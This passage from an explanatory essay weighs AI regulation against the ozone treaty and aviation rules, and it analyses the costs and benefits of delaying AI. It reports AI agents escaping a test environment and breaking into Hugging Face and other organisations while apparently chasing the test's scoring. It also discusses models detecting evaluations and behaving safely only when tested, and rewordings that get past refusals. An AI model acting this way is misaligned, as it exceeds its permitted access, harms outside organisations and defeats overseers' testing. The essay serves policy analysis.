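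**Trade measures.** Members of the treaty agreed to stop buying CFCs from countries that stayed out, and later to stop selling to them. They also restricted imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. For example, a country that saved $10 million a year by continuing to use CFCs, but earned $50 million a year from exporting refrigerators, would lose money by staying out once members accounted for more than a fifth of those exports. The pressure to join therefore grew with each new member. In the example of two firms in different countries, the rule failed because it did not cover the foreign competitor, and the trade measures addressed that problem.

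Threats alone might not have persuaded poorer countries to join. They had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer countries agreed to help pay their costs. China and India had both objected that the original treaty offered too little help, but China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every country in the United Nations has since joined.

**Substitutes.** Companies replaced CFCs faster and more cheaply than many of them had predicted. Some switched to water-based cleaning or to simple gases such as butane, while others used hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage the ozone layer. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the treaty's members agreed to reduce them too. As with the flame retardants in sofas, a ban on one chemical led companies to another that caused a different kind of harm, but this time the treaty already had a procedure for adding chemicals to its list.

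### The world without the treaty

Researchers can only estimate what regulating CFCs prevented by simulating a world without the regulation. *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (Newman et al., 2009) uses a computer model of the atmosphere in which CFC production grows by 3% a year. In the simulation, the world loses 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By 2060, sunburning radiation in summer more than doubles at the latitudes of Europe and the United States.

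The simulation probably exaggerates the treaty's effect, because it assumes that nobody would have reacted as the damage grew. Governments would surely have restricted CFCs eventually, perhaps after a sharp rise in skin cancer. But they would have acted late, and the CFCs already in the air would have kept destroying ozone for decades.

The evidence that the treaty worked is still much better than the evidence that nuclear rules prevented meltdowns. Ozone loss was steady rather than a matter of luck, and scientists could measure each step. Countries reported that they had nearly stopped making CFCs, the amount in the air began to fall, and the ozone layer has started to recover. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that most of the layer would return to its 1980 level by about 2040, and the part over Antarctica by about 2066.

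The same measurements exposed cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories, and emissions soon fell. Secret production was harder to hide from monitoring stations around the world than from inspectors.

### What made the agreement possible

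It helped that governments had only a few CFC producers to watch and that nobody had to give up refrigerators or air conditioning. The first treaty also required only a 50% cut, which countries could accept before they knew whether substitutes would work for every use. Scientists and engineers then reviewed the evidence every few years, and member countries tightened the limits as it became easier to meet them.

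Perhaps most importantly, the United States, the largest user of CFCs, expected to gain from acting whatever other countries did. In the 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer over more than a century. Even if the United States had made the cuts alone, it could have expected benefits of about $1.4 trillion. Such long forecasts are very uncertain, but the benefits could have been fifty times smaller and still exceeded the cost. The United States was therefore like the firm in the earlier example, whose own expected losses were large enough to make it careful without a law. The trade measures and payments then gave other countries reasons to follow.

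## When delay is worth its cost

The studies of drugs, medical devices and apps treat slower innovation as a loss, because people wait longer for something useful. Many people who fear an AI catastrophe see slower AI as a benefit. Companies are making AI systems more capable while researchers are still learning how to keep them under human control. If capability gets too far ahead, somebody may launch a system that nobody can correct. Slowing companies down would give researchers time to catch up. Amodei's call to pace the frontier relies on this reasoning. Whether it is right depends on how much safer a delay makes the launch and on what people give up by waiting.

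### The break-even rule

A delay is worthwhile if:

cut in the probability of catastrophe × what the catastrophe would destroy > benefits postponed

We can estimate when delay is worthwhile by counting only people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average, and measuring everything in years of life at today's quality. If AI would raise welfare by 20%, each person would lose 0.2 of a year from a year's delay. Each would lose 40 years in a catastrophe, so the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than 0.2 ÷ 40, or half a percentage point. If AI would double welfare, each person would lose a full year from the delay, which would then have to cut the risk by more than 2.5 percentage points.

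This calculation doesn't count the benefits of AI among the things a catastrophe would destroy. If AI doubles welfare, each of the 40 years lost would have been worth two of today's, so the threshold falls to 1 ÷ 80, or 1.25 percentage points.

| Effect of AI on welfare | Cost of a year's delay | Simple threshold | Threshold counting the gain in what is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 20% | 0.2 years | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
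| Doubled | 1 year | 2.5 points | 1.25 points |
| Ten times as high | 9 years | 22.5 points | 2.25 points |

The threshold in the last column stays below 2.5 points however good AI turns out to be, because a year's delay takes away at most one of people's 40 better years. Whether the delay is worthwhile then depends largely on how dangerous AI is to begin with. If AI would double welfare and the risk is only 1%, a year's delay isn't worthwhile even if it removes the risk completely. At a 20% risk, the delay only has to remove about a sixteenth of the risk to be worthwhile.

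If AI speeds up medicine, a delay must reduce risk by more to be worthwhile, because some people will die before the cures arrive. About 62 million people die each year. If AI would give a tenth of them another 20 years, a year's delay would lose about 124 million years of life. The world's 8 billion people have about 320 billion years left between them, so this loss raises the simple threshold by only 0.04 percentage points. If AI would instead end ageing, everyone who died during the delay would miss a very long life. They are about 0.8% of the population, so a year's delay would have to cut the risk by roughly 0.8 percentage points.

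Counting future generations has the opposite effect. If humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years at its present size, a catastrophe would destroy 250 times as many years of life as under the 40-year assumption above. Even if AI would double welfare, the simple threshold falls from 2.5 points to 0.01. People who give future generations this much weight should accept almost any delay that lowers the overall risk of extinction and reject any delay that raises it.

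### What has to go right during the delay

A delay helps only if people use the time for safety work that succeeds. A company that can't launch its model might spend the time making it more powerful instead. A limit on training would prevent some of this, but it could also deprive safety researchers of the systems they need to study. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects safety research to go fastest just after companies have built a system that far surpasses people but before they put it into wide use. Until then, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. If he is right, a pause now could achieve much less than one of the same length later.

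Delay is worthwhile only if rivals do not use it to get ahead. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first company to launch determines what happens to everyone. A careful company could launch today with a 5% risk or in a year with a 3% risk. If a careless rival would launch in six months with a 10% risk, waiting doubles the risk. Critics warn that research may also move abroad. Bostrom finds a pause by the leading company relatively attractive, because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But such a pause can last only as long as the company's lead, which he puts at a few months. Governments could impose a longer pause, but he fears that they would exempt their armed forces or never lift it. A permanent ban could count as an existential catastrophe if it deprived humanity of most of its prospects.

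For a delay to be worthwhile, the danger from AI must not grow during the wait. If chips and methods keep improving while a ban on large models is in force, companies could suddenly build much more powerful models when it ends, without having learned from the ones in between. Governments could reduce this problem by restricting chips too, or by lifting the ban in stages. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that a delay also prolongs people's exposure to other threats that advanced AI could protect them from, such as engineered diseases. He concludes that waiting tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all the others combined. If the other risks come to 0.1% a year, for example, each year of delay has to cut the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points to reduce the total.

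### How much risk is growth worth?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) examines how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In its first model, each year of using advanced AI raises income by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Americans appear to value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption per person. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should start using AI. As people become richer, they value their lives more relative to extra income, and they should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption.

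How long society should use AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. At a 1% annual risk of extinction, if every doubling of income adds the same amount to welfare, society should use AI for 40 years. Income would rise 55-fold, with a one in three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, when income has risen by 57% and the total risk has reached 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, society should never start under either assumption. Jones says he made up these risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

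In his second model, the risk comes only once, at launch, and AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting. A higher number in the first column means that extra income loses its value faster. At 2, each doubling of income adds half as much value as the last.

| Jones's measure (γ) | 10% annual growth | Unlimited income at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
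|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the middle row, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because welfare has a ceiling. An average American is at 6 on a scale that ends at 7, so unlimited wealth would improve life by only a sixth. By the simple break-even rule, delaying that wealth by a year would be worthwhile if the delay cut the risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points. The model sets no such ceiling on the value of longer life, which is why medicine raises the acceptable risk so much.

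Jones also finds that giving more weight to the future can justify either caution or haste. If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable existential risk falls, because more is at stake. If it also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can exceed 90%, because all future generations would live longer too.

That figure compares using AI now with never using it. If waiting ten years would remove most of the risk, someone who cared about the distant future would wait, since ten years is a tiny part of what they hoped to gain. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until people can make it safer, but leaves this out of his models. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, includes safety progress during a pause. Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025, and in the new version, some pause is best in certain cases. Another reply, *Modifying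 Jones AI Dilemma Model*, shares Jones's assumption that society can make a collective decision about AI, but calls this "a big if".

### Waiting to see whether disaster comes

In Jones's models, society knows how dangerous AI is. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes instead that society learns this over time. Its example starts with a 20% chance that the new technology has a disastrous flaw. If the flaw exists, it takes 20 years on average to appear. Each year without a disaster therefore lowers the estimated chance of a flaw, which falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40.

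Industries can adopt the technology at different times. If disaster strikes, half of the industries already using it can't switch back, and they suffer damage worth one to five times their normal output. It is therefore best to start with the industries where the damage would be smallest and add others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%.

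In the model, full adoption should take almost 60 years if the technology raises growth to 3.8%. A more capable technology calls for slower adoption, even though it promises more growth, because it also does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay sacrifices little by comparison.

Without regulation, companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. But the case for waiting relies on the assumption that people learn about the danger equally fast no matter how little they use the technology. Critics such as Thierer argue that people learn mainly by using it. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might teach people more or might increase the risk, and they suggest experiments in a few industries.

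The economist Joshua Gans finds that in many situations, holding companies liable for harm after it occurs works better than restricting them in advance. His result is less relevant to catastrophes, because no company could pay for the damage.

### The case for haste

Bostrom argues that building superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for a fatal disease than playing Russian roulette, because everyone now alive will otherwise die within decades. He assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. People would then live another 1,400 years on average instead of 40. If the only choice were between launching now and never, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. If people gained only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

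When Bostrom lets people wait for safety research, the best choice is often a short delay. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which depend on the risk today and on how much of the remaining risk researchers remove each year:

| Share of risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
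| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is pointless when research is very slow, unless the risk is extremely high, and it soon becomes unnecessary when research is very fast. People who care less about the distant future should wait longer. If they value each year 3% less than the one before, the delay grows from eight months to 2.6 years.

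These delays are probably too short even on Bostrom's own terms. He assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which gives them an average of 40 more years to live. But his figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only about 0.8% of the population a year, because most people are young enough to survive a delay of a few years. With a death rate of 1%, which allows for some ageing of the present population, his formula gives a delay of about eight and a half years instead of eight months.

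In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, which were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Bostrom says he considers only people now alive, and a reply in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* defends this as one part of a more complex moral view. But that part alone can't settle how long to wait, because counting future generations can lower the threshold so much.

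Häggström also doubts that most people would risk everyone's death for a chance to live to 1,000, and wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. A vote would not remove the conflict, because old and seriously ill people have more reason to hurry than healthy young people, and some of them would die during a delay they had voted against.

### Delaying only the most dangerous uses

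A government could delay AI in some industries and allow it in others, for example by letting hospitals use it to read X-rays while keeping it out of the control systems of power stations. Acemoglu and Lensman show that, if companies bear only part of the damage in every industry, some rule of this kind is better than no regulation. Such a rule lets less dangerous industries use AI and makes the others wait until a set date.

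A single tax on all uses of AI may work less well, because it can't change which industries adopt AI first. As an invented example, suppose AI could do $100 million of damage through a social network, which would bear $1 million of it, and $10 million through a hospital, which would bear $8 million. In the model, the social network adopts AI first however high the tax is, even though its use is far more dangerous. Industry-specific rules can reverse the order, but only if regulators know roughly which uses are most harmful.

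A government could also limit who may use a powerful model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that this delays only people who can't get something similar elsewhere. In the paper's illustrative case, well-funded attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, such as by stealing a model, while ordinary defenders need 1.43. Keeping the model private would then give these attackers a lead of about four and a half months, but it could still be the better choice because it would also stop many less skilled attackers who have no substitute. Giving selected defenders early access could help too, but only if they strengthen their systems before attackers get hold of the model or its maker releases it to everyone.

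These narrower delays sacrifice fewer benefits because people can still use AI for medicine and other valuable work. They protect better against misuse than against misalignment. A rule that keeps AI out of power stations would not stop a system from escaping its developer's control during testing. To prevent that, a government would have to delay training the most capable models, which would also delay some of the medical benefits.

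## How far the evidence carries over to AI

Aviation rules, the 2007 mattress test and the ozone treaty all seem to have reduced harm, but they had advantages that a rule for AI may lack. People knew what the hazard was and could measure it. Frequent small accidents, or steadily growing damage, showed whether the rule was working. The technology changed more slowly than the rules, regulators had expert staff or advisers, and firms couldn't easily escape by moving abroad. Some regulators also had only a few firms to watch, which helped. A rule can succeed without all of these advantages, as the mattress rule did even though the United States has many mattress makers. But the fewer of these advantages AI has, the less reason there is to expect the same result.

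### Can regulators understand the danger in time?

Part of the hazard is now well documented. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), notes that AI models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The danger of extinction is much harder to specify. Chemists could explain how CFCs would destroy ozone a decade before anyone reported the hole over Antarctica. Researchers have no equally precise account of how people would lose control of an AI system, and they disagree about how likely it is. Regulators can therefore write a more exact rule against AI-assisted hacking than against misalignment.

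AI has also changed faster than the law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models later. The EU could not enforce those rules until August 2026. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early risks entrenching an ineffective policy, while one that acts late leaves people exposed to serious harm.

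California was quicker. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. From 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of the models and companies the law covers. That should make the law easier to update, though the legislature would still have to pass any changes.

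Governments are gaining expertise in AI, but it remains concentrated in the companies. The EU has an AI Office and a panel of independent scientists. California sends its AI incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The state is competing with AI companies for experts. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined that office, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI.

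### What a test can prove

The AI Act and the voluntary American risk framework both assume that a company can assess a system's risk before releasing it. But Levy and Perl point out that no major framework specifies an acceptable failure rate. Aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than about once per billion flight hours.

Setting a maximum failure rate for AI would not be enough, because nobody could check that a system met it. Aircraft engineers calculate the risk of a rare failure from the failure rates of separate parts. A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, has no separate parts with known failure rates, so testers have to run the whole system. If it passes all of *n* independent tests, they can rule out (with 95% confidence) only failure rates above about 3/*n*. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million tasks would take about 3 million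 tests without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only if the tests resembled the tasks people gave the system.

Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to the wording or format of a harmful request made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of getting past a refusal, a tester who tried one version would probably see the model refuse, but a criminal who tried 20 would have a 64% chance of at least one success.

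Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set an acceptable failure rate and the range of situations in which it applies. A statistical tool would then check whether a system complied. The tool makes many small random changes to an input, records the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer, and estimates how often the network would choose a wrong answer. On small networks of 300 artificial neurons, its estimates came within 1% of the exact value. This could suit a car's automatic brakes, their main example. But the method measures accidental errors, not deliberate attacks, and it needs a clear definition of a wrong answer. It is much less suited to a general-purpose model that people can use for almost anything.

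Companies mostly rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Even benchmarks of ordinary skills can be faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark it had helped create. The company audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that the tests for at least 59% of them rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Models had also seen some of the problems during training. In June the research group Epoch AI corrected its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Experts made these mistakes in code and mathematics, where there is usually a right answer, so they will probably make more when checking whether a system would deceive people.

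A good benchmark can also become less useful once companies compete on it. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which companies adjusted their research to raise their scores. Keeping the details of the benchmarks secret brought most scores closer to what users experienced, but made a few of them more misleading. The simulation used invented companies, so it only suggests what might happen. California's old furniture test, TB 117, is a real example of firms passing a test without making the product much safer.

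AI is harder to test than mattresses and sofas in one respect, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether records of conversations and tasks came from tests or real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. This shows that models can often spot a test, but it doesn't show that they usually change their behaviour when they do.

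Suppose an AI system does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 real tasks but behaves safely whenever it detects a test (the figures here are invented). If it detects 90% of tests, testers will see the dangerous behaviour on average once in 10,000 tests, and if it detects all of them, more testing will never reveal the problem.

Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers discovered the excess pollution by measuring emissions on the road. AI regulators could likewise monitor systems in real use, but a dangerous system might do serious harm before they noticed.

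### Auditing the company

If tests of a model prove too little, a regulator can also examine the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors should check AI companies' claims about safety, with access to unpublished information such as training methods, internal decisions and interviews with staff. They describe four levels of assurance:

- At level 1, roughly the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can judge only particular systems.
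- At level 2, they see more private information and assess the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- At level 3, they take still less on trust.
- At level 4, they could rule out any serious deception by the company.

Audits at Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Companies keep changing their systems, so an audit can go out of date within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want automatic monitoring and a new review after any major change or serious incident.

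It also matters who chooses and pays the auditor. An AI auditor who wants to keep a client would face the same kind of pressure as the Boeing employees who approved work on the FAA's behalf. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest an official body to supervise auditors, limits on moving between audit firms and AI companies, and research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they check.

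### The accidents of 2026

AI companies now have small accidents to learn from. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

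The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI and two outside groups published their findings on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that those tests dated back to April. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites during the summer.

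These incidents served as warnings and did little harm by the standards of aviation. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents that leading laboratories had recently disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. But the public heard about them late, and mostly from the companies responsible. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the European Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

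California's reporting law, SB 53, would probably have missed much of this. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if this clearly increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. If a company's AI agents broke into a stranger's computers without hurting anyone or deceiving the developer, the law would not require the company to report it, even though aviation regulators learn most from this sort of near miss.

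A count of incidents would be hard to interpret even with full reporting, because companies don't publish how often they run their agents. Suppose a company has 10 incidents in a million runs one year and 20 in 10 million the next. The count has doubled even though the rate has fallen by 80%. Airlines avoid this problem by counting flights. An apparent improvement could also mean that AI systems had become better at hiding what they did.

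### Copying aviation's reporting and investigations

Pilots usually avoid a penalty for honest mistakes they report, which encourages them to come forward. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) drew on transport, health care and cybersecurity to propose a system for AI in which companies would have to report serious incidents, while employees and the public could report others voluntarily.

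SB 53 includes parts of a reporting system like aviation's. Members of the public can report incidents, the state keeps companies' reports out of public records, and the law protects certain employees who raise concerns. But it doesn't offer the leniency that pilots get. Extending it to AI companies would be risky, since a company could escape the consequences of carelessness by reporting it promptly. The law would be closer to the aviation system if it protected engineers who report honest mistakes but kept penalties for their employers.

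AI also has no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack came closest, but METR is a private group without the NTSB's legal power to demand evidence. An official investigator could choose its own cases without needing a company's invitation. It could also criticise the regulator, as the NTSB did after the collision over Washington.

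Congress has moved a little in this direction. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties formed an AI safety group in the House that plans to assess the causes of incidents and inform Congress. But politicians drawing on their contacts are a poor substitute for permanent investigators. Representative Lori Trahan is also rewriting the Frontier Act to expand incident reporting and require audits of companies that use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Anthropic's draft bill would require outside evaluators to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours.

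### A few companies in more than one country

Regulators have few frontier developers to watch. Nagrath cites a count of only 12 that had probably passed the EU's training threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, and the AI Act applies to any of them that sells in Europe.

But the number of calculations used in training is an unreliable guide to which models need watching. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that a company can make a model more capable after training by letting it work longer on each problem or try many answers. In one of the paper's illustrations, a model trained with 10²⁴ calculations could then match one trained with 10²⁶, while staying below both the EU's threshold and California's threshold of 10²⁶. This supports Broughel's doubts about using computing power to measure danger.

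Prabhakar and colleagues report that by mid-2026, independent assessments put leading Chinese AI systems about three to eight months behind the best closed American ones. If an American model acquired a dangerous ability in January, a Chinese one might therefore have it between April and September. The estimate is for general performance, so a particular ability could spread sooner or later.

Many Chinese companies release open models, which anyone can download and run. The FAA can order every owner of a faulty aircraft to repair it, but no regulator can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Users can also remove a model's safeguards through further training. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor or control AI systems in use and found that some commercial technology already existed for fifteen. None was adequate against a powerful government that ran the model itself.

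Governments can restrict the chips needed to train large models, which are harder to copy than software. So far the United States has done this inconsistently. Lau and colleagues report that by May it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres in other countries.

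A treaty could close more of these gaps, but AI is harder to inspect than CFCs. Monitoring stations can detect illegal CFC production by sampling the air, whereas nobody outside a data centre can easily tell what its chips are calculating. A treaty also has to seem fair to the country that is behind. Hatz reviews research on the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because it saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A Chinese state newspaper has made the same complaint about Amodei's proposals. The EU renewed its push for a global AI agreement after the American elections in November, but the Commission's president expects an agreement to take time.

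### AI compared with the other cases

These are rough judgements, and a single cell can hide large differences between products or countries.

| Condition | Aviation | Mattresses | Nuclear power | Ozone layer | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known hazard | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly for misuse, disputed for loss of control |
| Test that measures it | Mostly | Yes for flames, weaker for cigarettes | Partly, through calculation | Yes, in the atmosphere | No |
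| Frequent small accidents | Yes | Yes | Near misses | Not needed, because damage was steady | Yes, but companies disclose them late |
| Technology slower than the rulemaker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Few firms to watch | Few aircraft makers, many airlines | No | Yes | Yes | Yes for the leaders, no for users of open models |
| Regulator with expertise | Yes, but it relies on company staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Growing |
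| No escape to another jurisdiction | Mostly | Yes, for sales in the US | Yes | Yes, once nearly every country had joined | No |

AI resembles nuclear power in that the feared catastrophe is too rare for its frequency to be estimated from past cases, but reactors, unlike AI systems, change slowly and can't be copied. AI resembles the CFC industry mainly in having few leading producers. The mattress rule is the weakest guide to preventing extinction, because its success depended on burning a sample in a laboratory, and extinction can't be tested that way.

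### The rules that exist

**The EU AI Act** requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to businesses that build on them and respect copyright. Providers of models above the 10²⁵ threshold must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties combine disclosure with required safety management. The maximum fine for breaking them is €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also restrict a model or remove it from the market.

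**SB 53** has similar aims but gives companies more freedom. A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million a year must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Any frontier developer must report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These rules also require disclosure and safety management. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill doesn't prescribe particular standards for what companies disclose.

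New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same two forms. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the act closer to SB 53. One remaining difference is that companies will have only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Illinois goes further by requiring an independent audit each year to check whether developers comply. This combines required safety management with outside inspection, but the audits don't begin until 2028, according to Tam's *United States*.

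The six companies that signed the **White House Accord on Super Intelligence** in September 2026 face no legal penalty for breaking it, so it isn't regulation. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its main elements as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check those controls and hire an outside evaluator. But the accord names no common auditor and specifies no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could therefore choose a lenient evaluator and still claim to comply.

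The federal government also has a voluntary arrangement for examining AI models before release. An order that President Trump signed in June asks companies for a month of early access to their models, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). The arrangement resembles the testing stage of pre-market approval but gives the government no power to refuse approval. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies asked the president to publish the still-confidential framework for the reviews.

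None of these measures sets a safety result that a frontier model must achieve or requires a company to get permission before training or releasing one. This makes them unlike the mattress test, aircraft certification and the ban on CFCs, so evidence that those rules worked supports future AI standards more than it supports current AI laws.

### Has any of this reduced the risk?

No published evidence yet shows that an AI law has reduced the risk of a catastrophe. Prabhakar and colleagues compare the provisions of national policies in detail but don't assess their results. California's first official summary of incidents is due in 2027 and will omit any incidents the law doesn't cover.

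The 2026 accidents don't show that the laws failed either. SB 53 had been in force for only six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and nobody knows how many accidents would have happened without it. A law that makes companies more open can also increase the number of accidents people hear about.

Companies' published safety plans are weak evidence that SB 53 has succeeded, because many existed before the law. According to SB 53, the major developers were already publishing such plans voluntarily, so the law may have partly required them to do what they already did. But it now forbids them to stop publishing plans or to make materially false statements about them. They can still weaken a plan if they publish the new version and a reason within 30 days. The law was already in force in February when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

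The clearest effect of AI regulation so far is that governments can ask companies better questions. The Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic might produce information that neither company would have volunteered. Whether that makes anyone safer depends on what the Commission does with the information. In Europe, the drawbacks of AI rules have been more visible than the benefits. Data protection law delayed some models, but the AI Act played no clear part in those delays.

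### The view that the rules are far too weak

Some critics think existing laws lack the means to enforce even their modest requirements. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their plans and has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the bill, said it "does a little, not enough".

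The penalties under SB 53 are small as well. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million, according to BillTrack50 (2025), a service that tracks legislation. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year earns that in about ten minutes. The EU's maximum of 3% would cost the same company $1.5 billion, but European officials have to detect a violation first. Supporters of an open letter that Uuk summarises, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, warn that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations and to use its full powers, including fines and removal from the market.

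California's government seems to agree that more is needed. On 18 November it recommended new safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

People who expect advanced AI to kill everyone by default have a deeper objection. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (August 2025), from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that no government had come close to a serious response. In their experience, politicians often assumed that companies had AI under control, while people in the industry assumed that regulation would solve the problem. Governments have done more since then, but a company that obeyed every law described here could still build a system that nobody could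 control. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, better incident reports would be of little use, because nobody would survive the worst incident to learn from it.

### The view that the rules come too early

Other critics think the greater danger is locking in the wrong rules. Cochrane wants governments to wait until they have seen AI's actual effects. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* is more favourable to SB 53, but for a related reason: it prefers disclosure to technical requirements or advance approval because lawmakers can then base later rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

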